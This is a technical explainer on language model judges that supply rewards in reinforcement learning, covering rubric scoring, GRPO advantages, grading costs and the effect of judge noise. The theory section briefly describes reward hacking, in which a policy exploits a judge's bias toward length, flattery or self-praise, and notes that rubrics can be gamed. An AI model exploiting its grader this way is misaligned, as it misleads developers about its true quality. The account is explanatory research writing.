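# Language model judges in reinforcement learning: the cost and instability of live grading, and scoring in advance

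## How a language model judge supplies the reward in training

A language model judge, also called a grader, verifier or LLM-as-judge, is a language model that scores the output of another language model. Developers use judges in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and each complete answer sampled from it is called a response, or a "rollout" in many papers. In live grading, the judge scores each new response during training, before the update that uses the score.

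Live grading puts a second large model inside the training loop. Training has to wait for that model's grades, the developer has to pay to run it, and its errors become part of what the policy learns. So researchers have looked for ways to do some or all of the grading before training starts.

### Tasks that a program can check, and tasks that it cannot

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model on mathematics problems with known answers. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Researchers call these verifiable rewards.

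Medical advice has nothing comparable to match against. Two good answers to the same patient may share hardly a sentence, and a bad answer may contain every expected keyword. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) lists clinical advice, scientific exposition, instruction following and creative writing as tasks where such programs do not apply. Research reports are another case. According to *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of grading criteria for language models, a good report has to cover the question, draw on reliable sources, keep its facts consistent and present them clearly. A program cannot tell whether the evidence in a report's third paragraph supports the conclusion in its fourth. Developers use a language model because it can at least attempt that assessment.

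The subject of a question does not fully determine whether a program can grade the answer. One chemistry question in a training set from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. A program could check that the answer is ethanol, but the explanation needs a reader, and it carries most of the points in the grading scheme for that question.

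### Rubrics and the rubric score

That grading scheme is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt against which the judge scores a response. In a medical example from the same work, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (a dangerous excess of acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria. One, with weight 5, requires a clear recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. Another, with weight 3, requires the steps of the calculation, and an optional one, with weight 2, covers what the patient's blood values indicate.

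The usual rubric score is the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, K is the number of criteria, and v is 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. When all weights are positive, the score lies between 0 and 1, so scores remain comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

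Suppose that the rubric consisted of only the three criteria above, with a total weight of 10, and that the policy produced four responses:

| Response | Criteria satisfied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | dose (5), blood values (2) | 0.7 |
| B | dose (5) | 0.5 |
| C | calculation (3), blood values (2) | 0.5 |
| D | calculation (3) | 0.3 |

B and C get the same score, although C never states the safe dose. The training algorithm receives the verdicts as one combined number, with no record of which criteria produced it.

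Papers differ in how they treat faults. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) and *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) give undesirable properties negative weights and divide by the positive weights only, so a response with enough faults can score below zero. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase each pitfall as something to avoid, so that avoiding it earns points. They also note that a verifiable reward is a special case of the formula, in which the rubric has a single criterion with weight 1 and a program checks it.

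### One step of GRPO

A training algorithm then uses the score to update the policy. Many experiments with rubrics use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. One GRPO step works as follows.

1. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
2. A scorer assigns a reward to every response. In live grading the scorer is the judge.
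3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each response, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The algorithm updates the policy, raising the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowering the probability of those with negative ones.

In the example, the mean of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 is 0.5, and the standard deviation is about 0.141. Response A therefore has an advantage of 0.2 / 0.141, or about +1.41, B and C have 0, and D has about −1.41. (Some implementations divide by the group size minus one for the standard deviation, which would give about ±1.22.) The update makes A more likely and D less likely, and the rewards of B and C contribute nothing to it.

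Every token (a word or word fragment) in a response receives the same advantage, so the sentence in A that states the dose counts the same as any filler around it. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty discourages large drift from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy. The next step samples new responses from the updated policy, and these also need scores.

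Proximal Policy Optimization, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, trains a separate value model to estimate the expected reward. That model is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of compute. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as the estimate.

With this design, only score differences within a group affect training. If a judge adds 0.2 to every score, the advantages don't change, and a group in which all responses score the same provides no training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences, so scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 would produce the same advantages as the scores in the table.

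### What the judge receives and what it returns

A judge can score a response in several ways. In the simplest, it receives the prompt and the response and returns a single overall rating, with no guidance beyond the scale on what merits each score. Gunjal and colleagues asked for an integer from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("excellent") and rescaled it to between 0 and 1.

Giving the judge a reference answer as well narrows that freedom. An expert or a stronger model writes the reference, and the judge is told to use it as a benchmark. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) uses this as its standard GRPO setup, with a 1–10 scale and Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, as the judge. The method needs a reference for every prompt, and a sound response may lose points if it differs in approach from the reference.

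With a rubric, the developer can call the judge once per criterion. The judge answers one narrow question per call, such as whether the response recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and ordinary code computes the weighted sum. The judge can also give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews of scientific papers, has the judge score each requirement from 1 to 5. The number of calls is the number of responses times the number of criteria, so sixteen responses and seven criteria require 112 calls for a single prompt.

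Alternatively, one call can cover the whole rubric, which brings the number of calls back to sixteen. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, the judge returns the full list of verdicts, and code applies the formula as before. In the variant that Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge receives all the criteria with labels such as "essential" or "optional" and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The judge weighs the criteria itself, so the formula isn't used and the developer doesn't have to tune weights by hand, which Gunjal and colleagues found difficult. However, *The Rules of the Game* observes that nobody can see how much each criterion contributed to the rating.

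The judge can also compare responses with each other. In *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it picks the better of two responses on one criterion at a time, for every pair in the group, and the reward is built from each response's win rates. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so this method also increases the number of calls. A win rate is awkward to store and reuse because it depends on the other responses in the group.

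### What developers can prepare before training

Developers can prepare three things in advance: a rubric, scores for a stored set of responses, or a scorer that is trained on such scores and needs less compute than the original judge. Each removes a different part of the work from the training loop, and readers can't reliably tell from the word "offline" which one a paper uses.

Preparing the rubric is by far the most common kind of advance work in the literature on rubrics, and a judge must still grade the responses during training. Gunjal and colleagues had strong OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt before training. During training, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, graded all sixteen responses to every prompt. Rezaei and colleagues (2025) call criteria that people or models create beforehand "offline rubrics", and in their experiments a judge scores each new response against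 them. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* likewise describes an "offline rubric-generation step", after which a judge rates every response during training. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also synthesizes questions and rubrics from scientific documents offline, then has a fixed judge evaluate each response.

These authors use "offline rubric" to mean a rubric that stays fixed during training, in contrast to one that changes. Ding and colleagues, for instance, train a rubric generator alongside the policy because, they argue, fixed criteria stop separating good responses from better ones as the policy improves. Both approaches still use a judge during training, so a reader who takes "offline rubric" to mean "no judge during training" will misread most of this work, including its costs.

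When scores are stored, the judge grades a fixed collection of responses once, and training looks up the results without running the judge again. Each score applies only to the response that was graded. If the policy in the example produced a fifth answer about the acidosis patient, the file would contain no score for it, so ordinary GRPO, which samples new responses at each step, would have no reward to train on. Precomputed scores are therefore used with methods that learn from the stored responses themselves, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "offline training" in this sense, for training on fixed datasets built or filtered with the help of rubrics.

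The remaining option, which can score new responses, is to collect judgments in advance and train a reward model on them, a network that outputs a single score for a response. The reward model then replaces the judge during training. DeepSeek-AI did this to train R1 for helpfulness. Its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of responses four times, with the order randomized because judges tend to favour a position. The developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses, and ended up with 66,000 pairs. The resulting reward model was not small, since it had the same architecture as R1 with an added output for the score. A reward model usually saves computation because it outputs only one number, whereas a judge may write out its reasoning first.

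A reward model can score new responses by generalizing from those in its training data. As the policy changes, its responses come to differ from that data and the scores become less reliable, which the literature calls staleness. Stored scores have a related problem, because they stay correct for the responses already scored but don't cover the new ones the policy produces.

### A short history

Language models first supplied reward through labels prepared in advance. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. Their model produced two responses to each prompt in a set designed to provoke harmful answers. A feedback model then received both responses and a multiple-choice question, such as which response was less harmful, based on one of sixteen written principles drawn at random.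 The probabilities it gave to the two responses became the label.

Bai and colleagues gathered 182,831 comparisons in this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and trained a preference model, which is a reward model that learns from pairs of responses. The preference model then supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, and the feedback model had no further role. They had already considered that the preference model could go stale. They generated the pairs with the same model from which reinforcement learning would start, so that the responses in the pairs would resemble those scored during training, at least early on. They also proposed refreshing the preference model with new AI labels as future work.

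A year later, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared this route with a more direct form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model rated each new response from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model in between. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the language model gave to each.

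Human annotators preferred the directly trained policy's summaries of Reddit posts 60% of the time when the same small model supplied the feedback in both versions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the direct route did better because it avoids staleness and does not require training a reward model to imitate the judge.

That comparison used the same size of judge for both methods, but in practice the sizes can differ. A labeller that finishes before training starts makes far fewer calls, so a developer can afford a larger one, as Lee and colleagues note. Their largest labeller agreed with human preferences on summaries 78.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the small one. Annotators preferred the policy trained with the large labeller's reward model over the starting model in 71% of comparisons, and the policy trained directly on the small judge's scores in 74%. The experiment favours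 live scores when the same model supplies both kinds of feedback, but it does not settle whether live scoring by a small judge is better than labelling in advance by a much better one.

Rubrics came later in this line of work. In 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* combined prompt-specific rubrics with a live judge and GRPO. By June 2026, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) were describing rubric-based reinforcement learning as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks.

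## Measurements of what live grading costs

Researchers have measured live grading in very different setups, and the judge's share of training step time ranges from 7% to more than half.

### Counting judge calls

The number of judge calls in one training step is the number of prompts times the number of responses per prompt. If the judge checks each criterion separately, this is also multiplied by the number of criteria.

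In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei and colleagues compare GRPO with a method that needs no judge, and they report the total judge calls for whole GRPO training runs. These runs sampled 16 responses per prompt and went through the training set five times, so each prompt required 80 calls. The total was about 1.0 million calls for the 12,519 medical prompts and 1.6 million for the 19,806 science prompts. Each call covered a whole rubric. With seven criteria per rubric and a separate call for each, the medical run would have needed about 7 million calls.

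In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used 64 prompts per step and 32 responses per prompt, which required 2,048 judge calls per step. The calls could be long because the judge also received up to 50,000 characters of the scientific passage behind each question. Thirty-two worker processes each handled four responses at a time, so grading one step took about 16 rounds. Bhattarai and colleagues say the calls take up most of the time in a step, but they give no timings.

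Grading each criterion in a separate call can require more judge calls in total, even with far fewer responses. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sampled 8 responses for each of 64 prompts, but its rubrics averaged 11.5 criteria and the judge checked each one separately, which comes to about 5,900 calls. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also graded each criterion separately, in a smaller experiment.

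| Study | Prompts per step | Responses per prompt | Calls per response | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and colleagues | 64 | 32 | 1 | 2,048 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 64 | 8 | 11.5 | 5,888 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | 32 | 8 | 7.44 | about 1,905 |

Developers accept the extra calls because when a judge sees one criterion at a time, its verdict on one cannot influence its verdict on another. However, the number of calls can limit what the reward covers. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping assistant at Amazon with some criteria specific to the customer's question and others that applied to every response. They had written 18 general criteria, which alone would have required 4,608 calls per step, with 8 questions per step and 32 responses per question.

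Because of the cost of grading, Zhang and colleagues used only five of the 18 criteria in their main shopping experiments. When they trained with all 18, the rate of invented product identifiers fell from 7.67% to 5.47%, and the rate of products from the wrong category fell from 1.98% to 0.51%.

### Where the time in a training step goes

Zhou and colleagues give the clearest breakdown of a step in which grading takes the most time. They trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on medical questions, using one node of eight H200 GPUs, and ran the judge, Qwen3-32B, on an additional node. The judge wrote a short explanation with each verdict but did not reason at length before answering. Generating the responses took about 40 seconds per step, grading them took 60 seconds (52% of the 115-second total), and updating the policy took 15 seconds.

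Zhou and colleagues describe this as roughly a twofold increase in training cost, which reflects the increase in time, from 55 seconds to 115, but not the added hardware. If the two nodes are the same size and the developer reserves both throughout, GPU time per step rises about fourfold, because the judge's node is idle while the policy generates, and the policy's node is idle during grading.

A lighter judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, cut the grading time to 18 seconds. It has almost as many parameters as the heavier judge but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. The policy trained with it scored 48.9 on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria from physicians, compared with 56.4 for the policy trained with the heavier judge. The policy had started at 23.4, so the lighter judge lost more than a fifth of the improvement, though Zhou and colleagues call the loss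 slight. Repeated runs with the heavier judge differed by only about 0.4 points.

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on 32 H800 GPUs with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and measured a very different split. Generation took 71% of each training step, the update 22% and grading only 7%.

The main reason is a small number of very long responses. Three quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to the limit of 16,000, and the whole batch had to wait for them. The relative size of the models probably matters too. The judge in this experiment was half the size of the policy, while the judge that Zhou and colleagues used was more than four times the size of their policy.

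If grading takes a small share of the time in a training step, that share can grow when a developer speeds up the rest of the step. Gao and colleagues postponed prompts with very long responses and trained on them together in occasional separate steps. This made training on programming tasks 1.48 times as fast, and scoring then took up a larger share of the time.

Published compute figures may leave out the judge. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 16 H800 GPUs for training and another 16 for the judge. They report between 672 and 1,728 GPU-hours for each of their four main runs, counting only the training GPUs. The judge ran as a shared service, so they could not assign its GPU-hours to individual runs. If each run had exclusive use of the judge's GPUs throughout, the totals would double.

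Weng and colleagues also reduced the judge's work. Before training, they had a language model write small programs to check requirements such as word limits and forbidden phrases, so part of the reward needed no judge calls. They also switched off the judge's reasoning for the least important criteria, those with a weight of 1 or 2. In preliminary trials, this did not noticeably affect the quality of the reward.

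### Grading while the policy is still generating

The judge can start on a response as soon as the policy finishes it, without waiting for the rest of the batch. Papers call this asynchronous grading. If the overlap is complete, only the slower of the two activities counts:

step time = max(generation time, grading time) + update time

With the heavier judge, Zhou and colleagues calculate a step of max(40, 60) + 15 = 75 seconds instead of 115. With the lighter judge, the step takes max(40, 18) + 15 = 55 seconds, the same as with no grading. They did not time an overlapped run, and the formula gives the best case, since the judge cannot start grading the last response until the policy has finished writing it.

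Gao and colleagues built such a system, with a scheduler that sends each response for scoring as soon as it is finished and lets the judge share GPUs with other work. They report that the scheduler shortened training by a further 23.9% on average. That is more than expected from their profile, because hiding a stage that takes 7% of a step can save at most 7%. The gain is probably larger because they had already shortened generation, which makes grading a larger share of each step, and because the scheduler also handles programming tasks, where running the tests took 13% of a step.

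Overlapping grading with generation can also slow training down. *StageBreaker* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning for video generation models. Its judges are vision-language models, which examine many frames and write long chains of reasoning before they score a clip. Training was 20–29% slower when the judge had its own GPUs and graded during generation than when each stage waited for the previous one to finish.

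This happened because the judge's GPUs could no longer be used for anything else. They were idle for 64% of each step, after scoring had finished, while the other GPUs did all the generation and training. The other GPUs spent 13% of each step waiting for the last score, because GRPO cannot compute advantages until every response in the group has a reward.

Peng and colleagues reduced this waiting by changing the order of the computation. In the training update, the advantage only multiplies a quantity that does not depend on the reward, so their system computes that quantity while the judge is still scoring and multiplies it by the advantage once the scores arrive. The clipping rule treats positive and negative advantages differently, so the system computes a version for each and later discards one. Storing both versions takes little memory because the method trains only a small set of added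 weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

The system also moves other work onto the judge's idle GPUs and avoids processing each video twice during the update. With all these changes, training ran up to 1.41 times as fast as with separate stages and up to 1.81 times as fast as with simple overlapping. These figures come from video and may not carry over to text, but the underlying problem does, because the policy cannot use any GPU that a developer reserves for the judge.

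### A run with $12 of judge calls

Grading can be very cheap in small experiments. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with LoRA on about 320 prompts that tested whether it could follow complex instructions. The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, a paid Google model, and all its calls over 50 training steps cost about $12.

Over those 50 steps the judge graded 12,800 responses in roughly 95,000 calls, at just under a tenth of a cent per response. At that price, the medical run by Rezaei and colleagues would cost about $940. This estimate is rough because the fee depends on the length of the prompts, rubrics and responses, but it suggests that fees alone need not rule out live grading, even for a million responses.

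Training raised scores modestly. The average rubric score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. The policy from step 25 scored 0.795 on 81 validation prompts, compared with 0.756 before training. Rao and Callison-Burch picked that version because it scored highest on those same prompts, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

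They then generated new responses and had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, grade them. The gain shrank to 0.023, which was not statistically significant. The complete run with a live judge cost twelve dollars, but it gives only weak evidence that the policy improved.

### Rate limits, failed calls and retired judges

Many judges run on another company's servers, so training depends on that service. Providers limit how many requests a customer may send per minute, and some calls fail or time out. Rezaei and colleagues point out that such delays stall the update. One missing score can hold up a whole group. Autorubric, software by Rao and Callison-Burch, keeps requests within each provider's limits, stores earlier replies for reuse and can resume an interrupted evaluation.

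A call to the judge can also succeed but return unusable output. Judges usually have to answer in a fixed format so that a program can extract their verdicts, and sometimes they don't follow it. When this happens, Bhattarai and colleagues give the response being graded a reward of zero. They describe this as the conservative choice, and it prevents the policy from being rewarded for responses that cause such failures. But the training algorithm treats this zero the same as one given for a worthless answer.

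One unreadable judge output can greatly change the advantages in a group. In the acidosis example, the four responses scored 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and response A had an advantage of about +1.41. If the judge's output for A is unreadable and A receives zero, the group mean drops to 0.325 and A's advantage becomes about −1.59. The update then makes the best response less likely. The advantages of B and C rise from zero to about +0.86.

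Retrying the call avoids some of these errors but adds more waiting. Programs that check responses can also fail. Weng and colleagues rerun a checker that crashes or exceeds its time limit, and if it keeps failing they count the requirement as unmet. Autorubric separately lets a judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion when it lacks the information to decide. The developer chooses in advance whether that criterion then drops out of the score, counts as zero or earns partial credit.

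A provider can also withdraw a judge. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to evaluate their trained policies, but Anthropic retired the model before they had finished their additional experiments. They switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the scores changed drastically. On PLawBench, a legal reasoning benchmark, the model they started training from scored 53.97 with the old judge and 37.1 with the new one. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers cannot compare the later tables with the earlier ones.

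Their training judge was a different model, Qwen3-235B, so the retirement did not interrupt any training. If the training judge had been retired, the grading standard would have changed partway through training. Developers can avoid this by running a judge with downloadable weights on their own machines, as Zhou and colleagues and Weng and colleagues did, but then they must pay for the hardware.

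### Faster judges

Much of a judge's time goes into generating text, which a language model does one token at a time. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, built a judge that scores responses without generating any text. It uses rubrics that describe several levels of quality for a criterion, for example from 1 to 5. An encoder based on Qwen3-8B turns the response and each level description into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. RubriX then measures how similar the response's vector is to each level's vector and converts the similarities into probabilities. It computes the level vectors once per rubric and reuses them for every response.

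With the level vectors stored, RubriX took about 28 milliseconds per judgment on one H100 GPU, however long the rubric was. Paramasivam and Rajkumar compared it with an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge, which has to process the whole rubric for every judgment. That judge took 32 milliseconds when each of the rubric's five levels was 10 tokens long, and 516 milliseconds when each was 3,000 tokens long. RubriX loses most of this advantage on its first judgment with a new rubric, which took 423 milliseconds for the longest of these rubrics.

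The short-rubric figure is probably more relevant to reinforcement learning, because criteria such as "recommends about 150 milliequivalents" are only a few words long. At that length, the measured saving is only about 4 milliseconds. But the Qwen3-8B judge in this comparison returned a single letter. A judge that explains its verdicts, like the one Zhou and colleagues used, takes longer, so replacing it might save more time.

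The test conditions also differ from those of training. Paramasivam and Rajkumar sent one request at a time, whereas thousands arrive together in training. They also switched off a feature that saves a server from reprocessing the same text, which can speed up ordinary judges when many requests begin the same way. RubriX would take about 165 seconds to make the 5,888 judgments in one of Zhou and colleagues' training steps if it made them one after another on a single GPU, so even a fast judge has to work on many requests in parallel.

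RubriX's accuracy depends on how similar a rubric is to its training data. On new criteria from the same sources as that data, it chose the correct level in 75.4% of cases, compared with 49.8% for the Qwen3-8B judge and 57.1% for Jev, a commercial model that also scores options without writing text. But Jev was the most accurate on six of eight sets of human judgments.

RubriX was within about 5 percentage points of Jev on most of these sets, but it trailed by 14.1 points on pass-or-fail checklist items for legal answers. These items closely resemble the criteria used in reinforcement learning. None of the judges could reliably rank different answers to the same legal task correctly, and GRPO depends on such comparisons. These tests used fixed responses, so they cannot show how well a policy would learn from RubriX's scores.

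### What decides whether grading dominates a step

Grading usually takes a smaller share of the time when responses are longer. The policy writes a response token by token, while the judge can process the finished text in parallel and may need to write only a short verdict. Gao and colleagues expect the share to keep falling as responses in reinforcement learning get longer. A judge loses this advantage if it reasons at length before each verdict, as in the video experiments, or if it makes a dozen separate calls per response.

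When grading overlaps with generation, the judge needs to grade responses as fast as the policy generates them. Zhou and colleagues' judge handled 5,888 calls in 60 seconds, or about 98 per second. It would have to handle about 147 per second to finish within the 40 seconds of generation. If its speed grows in proportion to its hardware, that would take 50% more GPUs. The step would then take about 55 seconds, as with the lighter judge, and the policy would avoid the 7.5-point loss on HealthBench that came with using the lighter judge.

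This option suits developers who run their own judge and have spare GPUs. For those who pay a provider per call, overlapping shortens the run but doesn't change the bill. They can save money only by making fewer or shorter calls or by choosing a cheaper judge.

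## Theory: how a judge's errors enter the training update

A cheaper judge usually makes more errors, but some errors do much more harm than others. Random errors mostly slow training, while errors that favour a particular kind of response can teach the policy to produce it.

### Bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

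score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's error consists of noise, which changes at random when the judge grades the same response again, and bias, which persists, such as extra credit for length, flattery or self-praise. Wang and colleagues use this distinction to define reward hacking as a rise in the scores' average bias during training while true quality stagnates or falls. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so a developer who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge.

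Because GRPO uses only the score differences within a group, a judge's bias toward self-praise does not affect the update when no response in the group contains self-praise or all contain the same amount.

### How noise weakens the signal

Suppose that the true qualities of the responses in a group have a standard deviation of s, and that the judge adds independent noise with a standard deviation of e to each score. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and GRPO divides by this number:

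advantage = (true gap + noise gap) / √(s² + e²)

The true gap is the distance between a response's quality and the group's average quality, and the noise gap is the same distance for its noise. With a perfect judge, the advantage would be the true gap divided by s. Noise therefore multiplies the part of the advantage that reflects quality by

s / √(s² + e²)

This holds for large groups, and results for small groups vary around it. If s and e are both 0.1, the factor is 0.1 / 0.141, or about 0.71. A response one standard deviation better than average would have an advantage of +1 with a perfect judge. With this judge, it gets +0.71 on average, plus noise that also has a standard deviation of 0.71.

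Noise this large can reverse the sign of the advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the probability of a correct sign when the errors follow a normal distribution. For the response above, that probability is about 84%, so in about 16% of cases the update makes this better-than-average response less likely.

Averaging several independent scores for each response reduces the noise by the square root of their number:

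| Scores averaged | Noise (e) | Signal factor | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 2% |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.98 | almost never |

Averaging four judge scores per response already recovers most of the signal. Averaging twenty-five would raise the number of judge calls per step in Bhattarai and colleagues' run from 2,048 to 51,200, so it is more practical when the judge scores a fixed set of responses before training.

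Independent noise does not push the policy in any consistent direction. It largely cancels out over many groups, so it mainly slows learning.

### When all responses are equally good

If all responses in a group are equally good, s is zero and the advantages contain no signal. They are still as large as in any other group, because GRPO divides the noise by its own standard deviation. If a slightly noisy judge gives four such responses 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, their advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

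*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems, calculates the advantages for a group of eight responses. If seven receive the same score and one scores slightly higher, that one gets an advantage of +2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the difference in score. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the random error in the update from a single prompt. If the noise stays the same, halving the spread of the rewards quadruples this limit.

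One remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of the scores across the whole batch of prompts. If that is 0.2, the four advantages above shrink to +0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1. Another remedy is not to divide at all. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), this improved the quality and variety of responses when a reward model produced the scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

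According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards prevents prompts with widely spread rewards from dominating, which makes the updates less variable and training more stable. Dividing is reasonable if the judge can reliably separate the responses in a group, but not if their scores differ by no more than the judge's noise.

### One wrong verdict in the four-response example

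Response D in the acidosis example shows the calculation but never states the dose. Suppose that the judge wrongly credits it with the dose criterion, which has a weight of 5 out of 10. Its score rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the group mean from 0.5 to 0.625, and all four advantages change:

| Response | Correct score | Correct advantage | Score with the error | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
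| A | 0.7 | +1.41 | 0.7 | +0.58 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.96 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.96 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0.8 | +1.35 |

The judge got 11 of its 12 verdicts right, yet the update now reinforces the worst response most and makes B less likely, although B states the dose. If the judge makes such errors at random, later groups will offset this one. If it regularly infers the dose from a confident-looking calculation, every such group pushes the policy towards leaving the dose out.

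### Averaging over criteria

A rubric with many criteria limits the damage from a single wrong verdict. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the noise variance of the rubric score is the noise variance of one verdict divided by the effective number of criteria:

effective number = W² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K²)

Here W is the total weight. With equal weights, the effective number is the number of criteria. For the weights 5, 3 and 2, it is 100 / 38, or about 2.6. For 8, 1 and 1, it is about 1.5, because the score then depends mostly on one verdict.

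The independence assumption is doubtful when the same judge reads the same response for every criterion. A polished style might make it more lenient on all of them. If the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, the noise variance of the score never falls below half that of a single verdict, however long the rubric is. Bhattarai and colleagues warn that systematic or correlated errors do not average away. Averaging repeated scores from one judge is limited in the same way, because it reduces only the part of the error that changes between calls.

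Adding criteria can also weaken the signal. Suppose the responses in a group differ on only one of nine equally weighted criteria. Averaging all nine scores, instead of grading that criterion alone, shrinks the true differences to a ninth but independent noise only to a third, so the signal-to-noise ratio is three times worse. Averaging helps most when the better responses are better on many criteria.

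### Rewarding individual steps

GRPO also spreads each error over every token of a response. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge check 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems step by step. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. A single reward per solution reinforces those wrong steps and penalizes those correct ones.

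In their method, the policy writes its solution in numbered steps, and the judge assigns each rubric item to the step it concerns. The algorithm adds up the points for each step and compares them with the points for the same step in the other responses. A program checks the final answer, which has its own advantage. Each token then receives the sum of the two:

token advantage = advantage for the final answer + rubric advantage for the step

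The algorithm normalizes the rubric scores and the final-answer rewards separately, so noise in the rubric scores cannot distort the group mean and standard deviation used for the final answers. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 72.53% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 68.96% for one trained on a single rubric reward per response. When Xie and colleagues merged the two rewards into one but still assigned it to individual steps, the policy reached 72.06%. Most of the gain therefore came from assigning rewards to individual steps, and separate normalization added only about half a point.

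In Xie and colleagues' method, the rubric part adds to the advantage of every token in a step, so undeserved rubric points still raise that advantage. Their claim that no response can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric is therefore too strong. The method also scales the rubric points for each step to the same spread, which magnifies noise when all responses handle a step equally well. It also needs a final answer that a program can check, which most open-ended tasks lack.

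### Yes-or-no verdicts

Two error rates describe a judge that answers yes or no. The false positive rate, FP, is the share of failing responses that it accepts. The false negative rate, FN, is the share of satisfactory responses that it rejects. Let v be 1 if a response truly satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. A satisfactory response then scores 1 − FN on average and a failing one scores FP. A single formula covers both cases:

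expected score = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × v

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that if a judge's false positive rate (FP) and false negative rate (FN) are the same for all responses, its average score is FP + (1 − FP − FN) × the true score. If FP is 0.2 and FN is 0.1, satisfactory responses average 0.9 and failing ones 0.2. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the added FP. The factor of 0.7 narrows the gap between good and bad responses but does not reverse it. If all criteria in a rubric share these rates, the formula also applies to the whole rubric score, so true scores of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.69 and 0.41 on average.

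Overall accuracy cannot replace the false positive and false negative rates. If 95% of responses fail a criterion, a judge that rejects everything is 95% accurate. But its false positive rate is 0 and its false negative rate is 1, so the factor is zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

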